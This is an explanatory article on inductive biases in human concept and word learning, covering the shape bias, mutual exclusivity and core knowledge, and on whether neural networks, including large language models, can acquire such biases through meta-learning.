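# Human inductive biases in concept and language learning, and whether neural networks can acquire them from experience

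## What is an inductive bias, and why does fast learning need one?

An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner, human or machine, prefer one generalisation over another that fits the same data equally well. Psychologists study inductive biases to find out how people learn a new word, concept or rule from a handful of examples, which machine-learning researchers call few-shot learning. Neural networks, the programs behind most current artificial intelligence, have usually needed far more examples to do the same. One explanation is that they start with different or weaker biases.

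An inductive inference goes from what people have observed to what they have not. Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* gives the example of inferring that the next loaf of bread should nourish people because bread that looked like it has done so before. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume argued that nothing can justify such inferences in general. A learner must also decide which pattern the past examples belonged to.

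### Any set of examples fits endlessly many rules

The American philosopher W. V. Quine gave the best-known example of this difficulty in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist visits a people whose language no outsider knows. A rabbit runs past, a local says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But the word could just as well apply to brief stages in the life of a rabbit, or to undetached rabbit parts. These are present whenever a rabbit is, so pointing and asking "gavagai?" can never show which of the three meanings is right. In a passage reproduced in Sacramento State's *Quine's Argument Against the Idea of Linguistic Rules and/or Knowledge*, Quine remarks that the linguist simply assumes the speaker has a short word for rabbits and none for rabbit stages. Quine drew the radical conclusion that there is no fact about which translation is right. A theory of learning needs only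 the milder point that the linguist relied on an assumption to choose among meanings that fit the evidence equally well. Children who hear a new word are in much the same position, and they bring assumptions too.

Nelson Goodman, another American philosopher, found the same gap in ordinary prediction. For some future time t, a thing is "grue" if it is green and examined before t, or blue and not examined before t. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains, these observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally, but the two hypotheses imply different colors for the first emerald found after t.

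Goodman argued that "grue" can't be dismissed just because its definition mentions a time, since which definitions mention a time depends on the language one starts with. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if examined before t, otherwise green) would need to mention t to define "green". Goodman concluded that people prefer "green" because it is better "entrenched", meaning that they have used it successfully in many more past predictions. On this account, the preference comes from experience. Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, questions whether the riddle adds much to the old problem, noting that philosophers have long known that past patterns can continue in many ways. The paper also argues that the symmetry between the two vocabularies undermines Goodman's stronger claim. On either view, a learner needs some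 basis for choosing among the possible continuations.

Suppose a rule gives yes or no for each setting of two on/off switches. There are four settings and so 16 possible rules. Murphy, in *Bayesian concept learning cont'd*, points out that one observation rules out only eight of them. Observing three settings leaves two rules, which disagree about the fourth. A learner with no preference among rules therefore knows no more about the fourth setting than it did at the start.

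In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, quoted by Gordon and desJardins, defined bias as any basis for choosing between generalisations other than "strict consistency with the instances". Bias in this sense does not imply prejudice or error.

### Bayes' rule and a game with numbers

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives a way to write such a preference down:

$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(d \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

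Here d is the data and h is one hypothesis about the rule behind them. P(h) is the prior, the probability the learner gives h before seeing any data. P(d | h) is the likelihood, the probability of the data if h is true. P(h | d) is the posterior, the probability the learner gives h after seeing the data. The sum in the denominator runs over every hypothesis h′ the learner considers, so that the posteriors add up to one. Griffiths, in *Bayesian models as tools for exploring inductive biases*, treats the prior as the natural place to put a learner's inductive biases.

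Joshua Tenenbaum tested this account with a guessing game in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* (1999). A computer program accepts some of the numbers from 1 to 100 according to a hidden rule. The player sees a few numbers that it accepts and judges which others it would accept. When eight people saw 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated nearly every test number close to 1 if it was a power of two and close to 0 if it wasn't. The examples fit "even numbers" just as well, so why did nobody settle on that rule?

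Tenenbaum's explanation assumes that the examples are drawn at random from the concept. If a concept has 50 members, each has a 1 in 50 chance of coming up on any draw. Gureckis Lab's *Bayesian Number Game* works through the figures. "Powers of two" has six members here (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64), so the likelihood of drawing four particular examples from it is (1/6)⁴, or about 0.00077. For "even numbers" it is (1/50)⁴, or 0.00000016. The ratio is (50/6)⁴, about 4,800 to 1, because four random even numbers would be very unlikely to all be powers of two. Tenenbaum calls this preference for smaller concepts the size principle, and the preference grows exponentially with the number of examples.

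The hypothesis "powers of two except 32" has five members, including all four examples, and its likelihood is higher than that of "powers of two" by a factor of (6/5)⁴, or about 2. Yet nobody proposes it. Ben-Gurion University's *Bayesian Concept Learning* points out that only a low prior can keep a learner from choosing it. For a learner to end up favouring "powers of two" by 100 to 1, the prior has to favour it by about 207 to 1. Each further example that is not 32 multiplies the odds for the exception by 1.2, so if 32 failed to appear in dozens of draws, the same learner would come to prefer the rule with the exception.

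Tenenbaum's model leaves such sets out. It considers only 5,083 of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of numbers, each defined by a familiar mathematical property or an unbroken interval such as 16 to 23. Murphy notes that a learner who spread the prior evenly over all 2¹⁰⁰ sets could not learn efficiently. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, such a learner would give 32 and 87 the same probability of belonging to the concept, because nothing would distinguish one unseen number from another.

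People generalise less sharply from a single example. Given only 16, Tenenbaum's players rated 8 a little above 9, and 17 a little above 87. The model reproduces this by averaging over all its hypotheses, weighting each by its posterior. In Gureckis Lab's version, the number 16 alone gives 64 a probability of 0.74, 32 a probability of 0.34 and 17 a probability of 0.15. Tenenbaum's full model accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in people's ratings, compared with 74 per cent for a version without the size principle and 47 per cent for one that used only the smallest set consistent with the examples. Eight people is a small sample, and Tenenbaum chose the hypotheses partly with people's known intuitions about numbers in mind, so the fit shows that these preferences would suffice to produce the behaviour, but not where people got them.

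### Strong biases learn fast and can be wrong

Griffiths demonstrates the cost of a bias with curve fitting. The data are noisy points scattered around a quadratic curve, and three learners each fit the closest curve they can. One can draw only straight lines, one only quadratics, and one any polynomial up to the eighth degree. Griffiths ran all three on 100 random data sets of ten points each. The straight lines came out much alike from one data set to the next, and consistently wrong. The eighth-degree curves were right on average, but any single one could be wildly off, because it had bent itself around the noise. The quadratics did well on both counts. Statisticians summarise the result in one formula:

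$$\text{expected error} = \text{noise} + \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

"Bias" has a narrower meaning here than in "inductive bias". It is the gap between the true curve and the learner's average answer, and variance is how much the answer changes from one data set to another. When Griffiths gave the learners 100 points instead of ten, the variance of the eighth-degree curves almost disappeared. So a learner with plenty of data can do well with a weak inductive bias, but one with only ten points needs a strong one that suits the problem. If the true curve had been a cubic, the quadratic learner would have stayed wrong however many points it saw.

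A learner can soften the trade-off by ranking its options instead of forbidding some of them. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls this a soft inductive bias. Wilson fitted fifteenth-degree polynomials with a penalty that rose with each higher power of x, so the curve stayed simple unless a more complex one fit the data well enough to outweigh the penalty. On three test problems, this learner matched or beat both a plain quadratic and an unpenalised fifteenth-degree curve at every data set size. It still relies on the world being fairly simple. As Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) note in *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*, no learning algorithm beats any other when averaged over all possible problems.

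Bayes' rule does not specify where a prior comes from. Griffiths warns against treating the prior as a list of innate constraints, because knowledge from other domains and the limits of working memory also shape it. Researchers have long disputed how much of the human prior is innate.

### Neural networks and the sources of their biases

A neural network is a calculation that turns one list of numbers into another. The first list might represent a photograph and the second the label "dog". The calculation passes through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its own weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total and sends the output to the next layer. Large networks have billions of weights, which start out random and are adjusted during training. For each training example, the network produces an answer, and the training program measures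 the error, uses backpropagation to work out which direction to change each weight to reduce it, and adjusts the weights slightly. After training, the weights store everything the network has retained from the examples.

The transformer is the design behind today's large language models. It splits text into words or parts of words and represents each piece as a list of numbers. In each layer, a step called attention updates each piece's numbers with information from the other pieces, and the network calculates from the pieces themselves how much each should contribute. In "the dog that chased the cats was tired", the numbers for "was" can draw heavily on "dog", although "cats" is nearer. Developers first train these models to predict the next piece of text in enormous quantities of writing.

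A network's inductive bias has several sources, including its architecture, the fixed plan of its calculation. A convolutional network, a design for images, applies the same weights at every position in a picture, so what it learns about an edge in one corner applies across the whole picture. Another source is the training procedure. Many settings of a large network's weights usually fit the training data perfectly, and the procedure tends to arrive at some of them and not others. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) connects this tendency with a finding that complicates the classical trade-off. As a network grows, its error on new data falls, then rises, and then can fall again once the network is big enough to label its whole training set correctly. Wilson's explanation is that very large networks combine flexibility with a preference for simple solutions, much like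 the penalised polynomial.

The remaining source is past data. A network that has already learned one thing starts the next with weights that are no longer random. Wilson points out that image transformers have no built-in rule that an object stays the same when it moves across the picture, yet after training they can follow this rule more closely than convolutional networks do. Convolutional networks have the rule built in, but small errors in how they sample the image make them break it slightly. A network could therefore learn at least this bias from data instead of having it built in.

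### Learning to learn

Ordinary training does not make a neural network a fast learner. Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths (2024), in *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks*, note that ImageNet, a standard set of training photographs, has about 1,200 pictures per category, and that standard networks often generalise poorly when they get much less. One remedy is meta-learning, which trains the network on many small learning problems, or episodes, each with a few study examples and some queries that test what it learned from them. An inner process learns within each episode, and an outer process adjusts the network so that the inner one does better in later episodes. In an example from Binz and colleagues, the average lengths of insect species cluster around 10 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 3, and individuals vary around their species' average with a standard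 deviation of 2. A biologist finds three specimens of a new species, measuring 16, 12 and 15 centimetres. Their mean is 14.3, but Bayes' rule gives a best guess of about 13.8 for the next one, because the prior pulls the estimate towards 10. A network trained on thousands of simulated species learns to give nearly the same answer, though nobody has written the prior into it.

Some kinds of meta-learning still change the network's weights slightly for each new problem. In the kind that Binz and colleagues favour, the weights stay fixed, and the network takes the three lengths as input and outputs the prediction. Solving a new task from examples in the input, without changing the weights, is called in-context learning. Large language models do this too. Given a few examples of a task in the prompt, they often continue correctly, even though their developers never set out to train them on that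 task.

*Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) tested OpenAI's o1-mini on Tenenbaum's number game. With four examples, the model came about as close to the Bayesian predictions as people did. With one example, it accepted almost nothing except the number it had just seen. The variant of the Bayesian model that matched it best had no prior and chose the hypothesis with the highest likelihood. When the only example is 16, that hypothesis is the set containing only 16. Part of the difference between people and the model may come from the method, since averaging the yes-or-no answers of nine or more people produces a smoother curve than ten runs of one program. Because o1-mini dates from 2024, several generations of models ago, the result is poor evidence about current systems, but it does show how a learner without a prior behaves.

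People playing the same game bring years of experience with numbers, and perhaps something innate as well. This raises the question of which human biases a network can get from experience, and from what experience. The kind and amount of experience matter as much as the bias, because a network that picks up a human bias from more text than anyone could read in a lifetime is weaker evidence about how children learn than one that picks it up from roughly the language a child hears.

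## What do people assume when they meet a new word?

Like Quine's linguist, a toddler who hears "spoon" while looking at a spoon has several meanings to choose from. The word could mean the whole object, its colour, the bowl without the handle, or only this particular spoon. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied this choice by teaching children invented words in situations that leave the meaning open. The children cannot have heard these words before, so their interpretations reveal some of their assumptions.

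Ellen Markman, a pioneer of this work, proposed that children start from a few assumptions. The whole-object assumption is that a new word names a whole object, rather than a part, colour or material. Experimenters have found signs of this in twelve-month-olds, even when they made one part of the object stand out. The taxonomic assumption is that the word also applies to other things of the same kind. Young children otherwise often group things that go together. Markman showed two- and three-year-olds two kinds of dog and some dog food, and they tended to match a dog with the food. When the experimenter gave one of the dogs an unfamiliar name, they were more likely to pick the other dog. Children make this shift from about 18 months.

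### The shape bias

The taxonomic assumption doesn't specify what makes two unfamiliar objects the same kind of thing. Scientific American's *For Word Learning, Size Matters If You're A Dog* describes a 1988 experiment in which Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones tested this with two-year-olds, three-year-olds and adults. They showed a U-shaped wooden toy, called it a "dax", and brought out seven more toys. Some had the same shape but were larger or smaller, some were the same size but made from cloth or sponge, and some matched the dax in size and texture but had a different shape. The experimenter held up each toy and asked "is this a dax?", or held up two and asked which was a dax. Both children and adults went by shape, and accepted almost anything roughly U-shaped as a dax. Psychologists call this the shape bias.

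The researchers also asked which toys were alike without naming any of them. Shape guided those answers less consistently, which suggested that hearing a name drew attention to shape. In *How Specific is the Shape Bias?*, a 2003 paper by Gil Diesendruck and Paul Bloom, however, three-year-olds also chose by shape when asked for an object of the same kind, with no new name involved. The bias may therefore have as much to do with beliefs about kinds of object as with words.

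How children extend a new name also depends on what they are looking at. Nancy Soja, in *Ontological Constraints on 2-Year-Olds' Induction of Word Meanings*, taught two-year-olds names for unfamiliar objects and nonsolid substances. They extended an object's name by shape, but took a name for something like mud or sand to mean the substance. Kucker, Samuelson and colleagues review thirty years of such variations in *Reproducibility and a Unifying Explanation*. If a toy has eyes or shoes, English-learning three-year-olds want the texture to match as well as the shape. Two-year-olds learning Japanese already do this. Adults go by function when they know it, as Zuniga-Montanez, Kita and colleagues point out in *Beyond the Shape of Things* (2021). Landau's adults probably fell back on shape because nobody had shown them what a dax was for. Kucker and colleagues conclude that shape is a learner's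 first guess about a new category, and that people go on to learn much more about things like cups and pickles than their shape.

The original experiment was small by today's standards. *Examining the robustness and generalizability of the shape bias* pooled later research from 71 published papers and found strong overall evidence for the bias, but 405 of the 486 effects come from English-speaking children. The average effect is a little over half a standard deviation, but small studies tend to report larger effects than big ones. That can happen when journals prefer positive results, so the true effect may be smaller. The pooled results show no clear change between the ages of one and six. Kucker and colleagues report that vocabulary size predicts the bias better than age does, which would help explain the flat trend, since few of the pooled studies recorded vocabulary.

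### Mutual exclusivity

Young children tend to assume that a new word does not refer to something they already have a name for, even though the same pet can be called a dog, an animal and Spot. This tendency is known as mutual exclusivity. Markman and Gwyn Wachtel demonstrated it in six studies in 1988. In the first, three- and four-year-olds saw one object whose name they knew and one whose name they didn't. When the experimenter asked for an object using a nonsense syllable as its name, the children tended to choose the one they had no name for.

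The assumption also helps children learn words for parts, which the whole-object assumption would otherwise make difficult. When the only object in front of them is familiar, children tend to take a new word for one of its parts or properties, as *The role of speaker accuracy and mutual exclusivity* explains. Markman and Wachtel showed three-year-olds pictures, said a word, and asked whether it meant the whole object or just a part, tracing each with a finger. For an unfamiliar object, such as a lung with the word "trachea", the children chose the part on 20 per cent of trials. For a familiar one, such as a fish with the words "dorsal fin", they chose it on 57 per cent. Knowing a name for the object therefore made a large difference, but the children still accepted a second name for the whole object on more than 40 per cent of trials.

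In 2003, Justin Halberda tested when mutual exclusivity begins by tracking infants' eye movements. The infants saw a familiar object, such as a car, next to a new one, and were told to look at the dax. The 14-month-olds looked more at the familiar object, the 16-month-olds showed no preference, and the 17-month-olds looked more at the new object. Some other laboratories have found the effect as early as 16 months, while others have not found it reliably before 24 months, so the starting age depends partly on the method.

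There is evidence that children do not match new words to unfamiliar objects simply because they are drawn to new things. *One Function One Tool?*, a review of mutual exclusivity in humans and other animals, cites an experiment in which the effect persisted after children had handled both the familiar and the unfamiliar objects. In 2003, Markman and two colleagues tested toddlers without a new object in front of them. The toddlers were already holding a bottle when they heard either "find the bottle" or "find the press". Those looking for the "press" searched for longer, apparently because they did not think the bottle could be one. Diesendruck and Lori Markson argued instead that children reason about the speaker, who would have said "ball" if they wanted the ball. Both accounts predict the same choice in most experiments. *Bootstrapping the early lexicon* describes the mechanism as unclear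 and its origin in development as even less certain.

Bilingual children regularly hear two names for the same thing, which conflicts with mutual exclusivity, the assumption that each thing has only one name. In 2009, Krista Byers-Heinlein and Janet Werker tested infants aged 17 and 18 months and found that those learning one language relied on mutual exclusivity more than those learning two, while those learning three did not rely on it at all. The number of languages an infant was learning predicted the result, but vocabulary size did not. Other studies found weaker mutual exclusivity in bilingual children up to the age of six.

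But the difference between monolingual and bilingual children varies by task. Terry Au and Mariana Glusman found in 1990 that both groups accept two names for an object if the names come from different languages. In a 2017 experiment where the speaker looked at the new object while naming it, bilingual and trilingual four-year-olds did better than monolingual ones, perhaps because they pay more attention to a speaker's cues. *When Language Background Does Not Matter* (2025) found that both monolingual and bilingual children used mutual exclusivity, along with the social context, to learn new words. Growing up with two languages seems to affect when children apply the assumption more than whether they have it.

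### Fast mapping and forgetting

Together, these assumptions let a child guess a word's meaning after hearing it once. Susan Carey and Elsa Bartlett named this "fast mapping" in 1978. In their experiment, a teacher casually asked three- and four-year-olds to fetch the "chromium" tray, not the blue one, and the only other tray was olive green. The contrast with "blue" was enough to suggest that "chromium" was a colour, and the children still remembered something about the word days later. Learning exactly which colours it covered took them much longer.

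In 1997, Lori Markson and Paul Bloom tested memory over a longer period by teaching three-year-olds, four-year-olds and adults a new name for an unfamiliar object. The adults did better when tested immediately, but after a week and after a month all the groups did about equally well, with no significant decline. Children remembered an arbitrary fact about an object just as well as a name, so the memory involved may not be special to language. However, they extended only the names, not the facts, to similar objects.

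Later work found that children often forget new words they have just worked out. In a 2008 experiment by Jessica Horst and Larissa Samuelson, two-year-olds picked the right object for a new word but had forgotten the link five minutes later. Haley Vlach and Catherine Sandhofer suspected that earlier experiments had included memory aids, such as repetition, and when they removed these, children forgot much more. *Where's the Advantage?* (Bredemann and Vlach, 2021) tested mutual exclusivity with 39 preschoolers and 24 adults. Both groups used it to choose an object, but neither remembered those words any better than words they had worked out in other ways. A second experiment, with 85 preschoolers, gave the same result. These assumptions narrow down what a word could mean, but a child still needs to encounter the word again to remember it.

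### An invented language for adults

Most of the words in these experiments name objects, but many ordinary words, such as "twice", change the meaning of the words around them. Someone who has just learned the verb "photobomb" immediately understands "photobomb twice", because people build the meaning of a phrase from its parts and from rules for combining them. This property is called compositionality, and handling new combinations of familiar parts correctly is called systematic generalisation. For a long time the evidence that people can do this came mostly from thought experiments. In English it is also hard to tell how much of the ability comes from what people already know about words like "twice".

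Lake, Linzen and Baroni (2019), in *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions*, therefore taught adults a small invented language, in which the meaning of an instruction is a row of coloured circles. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, analysed the same people's answers again, so the two papers amount to one set of human results. Each participant saw a different pairing of words with meanings. In the version that the papers print, four words stand for single colours, among them "dax" for RED, "wif" for GREEN and "lug" for BLUE. The other three words are functions:

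| Word | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| fep | repeats the colour before it three times | "dax fep" gives RED RED RED |
| blicket | puts the colour after it between two copies of the colour before it | "wif blicket dax" gives GREEN RED GREEN |
| kiki | works out everything on each side of it, then puts the right side first | "dax kiki lug" gives BLUE RED |

Lake and colleagues chose functions that no single English word expresses, so that participants could not just translate.

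In longer instructions, the answer depends on the order in which the words apply. In "wif blicket dax kiki lug", the word "kiki" applies last, so it splits the instruction into "wif blicket dax", which gives GREEN RED GREEN, and "lug", which gives BLUE. "Kiki" then swaps the two, and the answer is BLUE GREEN RED GREEN. A learner who applied "blicket" last would put the result of "dax kiki lug" between two GREENs and get GREEN BLUE RED GREEN. Participants weren't told which order to use and had to infer it from the examples.

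The researchers recruited 30 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and excluded five who failed attention checks, leaving 25. Participants saw 14 study instructions with their answers, then answered ten new ones. The first three study stages each taught one function from two demonstrations, and the last combined the functions. One colour word, "zup", appeared only on its own during study but was in every test instruction. The examples stayed on the screen throughout, so poor memory could not explain a wrong answer. Participants could choose from six colours, two of which had no word.

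Answers matched the rules exactly in 80.7 per cent of cases. Someone who knew the answer's length but guessed the circles at random would get a two-circle answer right 2.8 per cent of the time, and longer answers far less often. People also coped with instructions longer than any they had studied. The most complex study example had five words and a four-circle answer. The hardest test instruction had six words and a six-circle answer, and 72.5 per cent of answers to it were right. The researchers excluded the five inattentive people, along with answers from stages whose study examples a participant had failed to reproduce. With nothing excluded, accuracy was 72.0 per cent, still far above guessing.

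In 24.4 per cent of all errors, people gave one circle for each word, as if "fep" or "kiki" were just another colour. Lake and colleagues call this the one-to-one bias, the tendency to map each word to exactly one unit of meaning. For "wif blicket dax kiki lug" it would produce five circles, with GREEN, RED and BLUE in the right places for "wif", "dax" and "lug" and arbitrary colours for the other two words. Among errors on instructions containing "kiki", 23.3 per cent came from joining the two sides without reversing them, which here would give GREEN RED GREEN BLUE. This is iconic concatenation, the tendency to put meanings in the same order as the words. Neither figure is large, and because fewer than one answer in five was wrong, one-to-one errors made up only about one answer in twenty. Errors also reveal a bias only when it leads to a wrong answer, so these figures leave out anyone who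 started with the same assumption and then corrected it.

### Guessing with little or no evidence

To see the biases more directly, Lake and colleagues gave another 22 people problems with no single right answer. In one, "dax" meant RED, and people had to say what "zup" meant with only RED and BLUE to choose from. Eighteen people answered with a single BLUE circle, and 20 gave some answer other than RED, as mutual exclusivity predicts. People relied on mutual exclusivity less when the examples went against it, and also when there were six colours to choose from instead of two. The six-colour result is surprising, because someone picking one colour at random would avoid RED more often with six colours than with two. Lake and colleagues suggest that with five unnamed colours left, mutual exclusivity gives so little guidance that people may conclude the experimenter doesn't expect them to use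 it.

In three further problems, people had to combine instructions without having seen any combined. They kept the order of the words in 93.9 per cent of answers. Three other problems set the biases against each other. Every colour already had a word, so a new word had to either share a colour, which goes against mutual exclusivity, or mean something more complicated than one colour, which goes against the one-to-one bias. People chose each option in exactly half of their answers.

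In the last experiment, 29 new participants saw no examples before guessing the meanings of seven instructions, such as "fep", "fep fep" and "fep wif", made from five invented words. All seven instructions were on one page so that participants could keep their answers consistent. Eighteen people (62.1 per cent) followed the one-to-one bias, 23 (79.3 per cent) followed iconic concatenation, and 27 (93.1 per cent) gave a different answer to every instruction, which Lake and Baroni counted as mutual exclusivity. Seventeen (58.6 per cent) followed all three, giving each word its own colour and putting the colours in the order of the words. For example, if "fep" was RED and "wif" was GREEN, "fep wif" was RED GREEN.

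The 93.1 per cent is weaker evidence of mutual exclusivity than it seems, because someone stringing colours together at random would also seldom give the same answer twice. The "dax" and "zup" problem is a better test. The other two results are harder to get by chance. Most people assumed, without any evidence, that the language worked like a simple code.

### When the assumptions help and when they mislead

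People can apply what they have learned to a new instruction only if they assume that each word has a stable meaning of its own. Someone who treated "dax fep" as a single label would learn nothing from it about "wif fep". Mutual exclusivity rules out other possibilities, such as every word meaning RED. The one-to-one assumption is correct for the four colour words in the invented language, and it helps the learner work out the rest.

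The same assumption is wrong for "fep", "blicket" and "kiki", and iconic concatenation is also wrong for "kiki", which reverses the order. Children's biases can mislead them too. The shape bias works for "cup" but not for "sand", and mutual exclusivity makes it harder to learn that a dog is also an animal. In the experiments, evidence usually corrected the mistake. Two examples of each function were enough for most adults, and two-year-olds can learn a second name for an object if they have only one word to learn at a time. These biases are soft, like the one in the penalised polynomial, and don't set fixed limits on what people can learn.

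The adult results can't be assumed to apply to children. Every participant had decades of experience with English and had probably learned algebra at school. They knew they were solving a puzzle, and the examples stayed in front of them, whereas a toddler has to pick words out of running speech and remember them. Iconic concatenation could come partly from reading, since English readers are used to taking in meaning from left to right. The evidence for continuity between childhood and adulthood is strongest for mutual exclusivity, which experiments have found in both toddlers and adults. For the other two biases, Lake and colleagues suggest only likely relatives. One-to-one mapping resembles the whole-object assumption if the circles count as objects, and iconic concatenation resembles telling events in the order they happened.

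Lake and Baroni, who later trained a neural network on the same task, aimed to model adults' skills, not how they acquired them. They note that children are not born able to combine meanings as adults do, and that this ability seems to change considerably between infancy and preschool. Years of practice with language may therefore explain some of what the adults assumed when they first saw "fep".

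## Which of these assumptions are innate, and which are learned?

A bias is innate if it develops without the learner having to acquire it from relevant experience. A toddler who learns that an object is called a "dax" and then applies the word to other objects of the same shape may have an inborn preference for shape, or may have noticed that most cups are shaped alike, as are most balls. We can't tell which from age alone, because even the youngest children in word-learning experiments have heard about a year of speech, and an innate trait can appear late, as adult teeth do.

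### Building blocks and experience

Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) argue in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* that people learn quickly because they have a few basic ideas about the world from early infancy and use experience to build on them.

Their argument starts with the fact that people learn from far less data than neural networks. Children learn nine or ten new words a day from when they start to speak until the end of high school, often from a few examples each. In 2016, a standard collection of handwritten digits for training neural networks contained 6,000 examples of each digit. One well-known network was trained on about 924 hours of play for each Atari video game. A person can learn one of those games, Frostbite, by watching an expert for a few minutes and then playing a few rounds. Networks have improved greatly since then, but the argument does not depend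 on the exact figures. Anyone who learns so much from so little must have strong inductive biases.

People come to the video game Frostbite with an understanding of objects and agents. They assume that the figure hopping across ice floes and the birds flying past are separate things that continue to exist and move in regular ways. If they watch an expert keep steering away from the birds, they infer that birds are dangerous without ever touching one. Lake and colleagues call these abilities intuitive physics and intuitive psychology.

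People also build new ideas out of old ones. Someone who sees a self-balancing scooter for the first time can describe it as two wheels joined by a platform, with a post and handlebars on top. Only the arrangement is new, so there is much less to learn. People form ideas about what causes what, too. Wood and money both burn, but people associate "flammable" more closely with wood, because burning matters to how they use it. Lake's model of handwritten characters similarly relies on causes, treating a letter as the series of pen strokes that produces it.

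The last ingredient is learning to learn, in which earlier tasks make later ones easier. Lake and colleagues think it works best combined with the others. For example, knowing what a wheel is helps someone learn about the next vehicle much more than having memorised only the overall look of a bicycle. They therefore suspect that training an ordinary network on many related tasks may not be enough to make it learn as people do. This premise is the most open to challenge because it is a prediction about networks that nobody had yet trained.

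The argument requires these ingredients to be present early, but they need not be innate. Lake and colleagues say they are less committed to any particular account of where the ingredients come from. If infants have them, the ingredients are available before a child faces a harder task, whether they are innate or learned in the first months of life.

### What young infants expect

Elizabeth Spelke, a psychologist at Harvard, makes the stronger claim that some of this knowledge is innate. Spelke calls it core knowledge and holds that it consists of separate systems, each for one kind of thing. *Core knowledge* (Spelke and Kinzler, 2007) lists four systems, for objects, actions, number and space, and suggests a fifth for social partners. *Précis of What Babies Know* (Spelke, 2023) lists six.

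Most of the evidence comes from measuring how long infants look at events, because they tend to look longer at new or unexpected ones. Spelke (1994) describes a 1973 experiment in which William Ball showed infants an object moving behind a screen, and then a second object starting to move. When Ball removed the screen, infants looked longer if the first object stopped short of the second than if it struck it. This suggests that they had assumed the objects collided behind the screen. Other experiments indicate that, by two months and possibly earlier, infants expect objects to hold together, follow continuous paths and not pass through one another.

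Young infants have no consistent expectations about shadows or piles of sand (Spelke, 2013). If they learned whatever patterns they saw, we might expect them to know something about shadows, which are everywhere. This suggests that infants have mechanisms specialised for objects. However, shadows also behave less regularly than solid objects and matter less to a baby, which could also explain why infants know little about them.

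Infants also expect people and other agents to pursue goals efficiently, and at about three months they begin to distinguish characters who hinder others from neutral ones. It is less clear how they do this. If one character blocks another's way to a box, an infant could judge the blocker unhelpful by a simple rule, such as "whoever stops a movement is bad". But blocking the way is kind if the box contains something harmful, and may be deserved if the other character is a villain, so the rule would need an exception for each new case. Lake and colleagues think it more likely that people reason about goals and beliefs, which covers all of these cases, but they acknowledge that researchers still disagree.

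Susan Carey, another Harvard psychologist, worked with Nancy Soja and Spelke on the experiment in which two-year-olds extended names for objects by shape and names for substances by material. The three concluded that children distinguish objects from substances before they have the words to do so. Carey also emphasises the limits of core knowledge. Infants can keep track of about three objects exactly and compare larger collections roughly, but neither ability lets them represent exactly seven. Children learn the meanings of "one", "two" and "three" over many months before they grasp how counting works. Carey argues that children use language and counting to build concepts that their innate ones could not express.

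There are several objections to the claim that core knowledge is innate. Two-month-olds have already spent hundreds of hours looking at things, so they could have learned even their early abilities. Infants also keep learning about objects as they get older. At around six months they expect liquids, but not solids, to pass through barriers, and by their first birthday they understand something about inertia and support. Finally, looking time is a coarse measure, since a baby may look longer at an event just because its appearance is less familiar.

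Moore and Lewkowicz (2024) object that calling core knowledge a product of evolution does not explain how it develops in an individual child. Genes don't contain beliefs about objects, so a full theory would have to describe how a growing brain comes to have them. Margolis and Laurence (2024), in *Concepts, Core Knowledge, and the Rationalism-Empiricism Debate*, accept that some concepts are innate but think Spelke's six systems allow too little innate knowledge. The infant experiments make it hard to believe that children start with no expectations, but they can't show which expectations came before any learning.

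### Teaching toddlers the shape bias

Another way to study where a bias comes from is to try to teach it to children who don't have it yet. Smith, Jones and colleagues (2002) did this with the shape bias in *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention*. They recruited 16 children aged 17 months, too young to extend new names reliably by shape, and randomly assigned eight to training and eight to a comparison group that received none.

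The trained children came to the laboratory once a week for seven weeks and learned four invented names, "wif", "zup", "dax" and "lug". Each name belonged to two toys with the same shape but different sizes, colours and textures. The experimenter, a parent and the child played with each pair for five minutes, and the experimenter named each toy at least ten times. Partway through, the experimenter brought out a toy with a different shape, said it was not a zup, and put it away.

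In the eighth week, the children had to find another zup among three new toys. One matched the zup they knew in shape, one in colour and one in texture. Trained children chose the one with the same shape 88 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent in the comparison group and 33 per cent for guessing. A week later, with entirely new names and objects, the trained children still chose by shape 70 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent in the comparison group. The trained children had learned something about names in general as well as what a zup looks like.

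The training also seemed to help the children learn object names at home. At the start and in the eighth week, parents filled in a checklist of the words their child said. Trained children gained 41.4 object names on average, and the others gained 13.8. The two groups gained similar numbers of other words.

Since the parents of the trained children had watched the sessions, they might have started naming things more often at home. Smith and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 24 more children, in which all three groups of eight came for weekly play sessions:

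| Training | Choosing by the trained property, for objects like the trained ones | Choosing by shape, for new names and objects |
|---|---|---|
| Names for toys grouped by shape | 66% | 65% |
| Names for toys grouped by colour or texture | 67% | 34% |
| Toys grouped by shape, without names | 62% | 32% |

Only the children who had heard names for toys grouped by shape applied the preference to new names, and only they learned object names faster at home. This makes the parents' enthusiasm a less likely cause of the first result. It also suggests that sorting objects by shape is not enough to produce a general shape bias, and that hearing names matters.

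Each group had eight children, so the size of these effects is uncertain, and an extra 28 words after learning four invented ones is a surprisingly large gain. The result is stronger evidence that children can learn the shape bias than of how much the bias speeds up their vocabulary growth. It does not prove that children ordinarily learn the bias this way, because the toys fell into much neater categories than real objects do.

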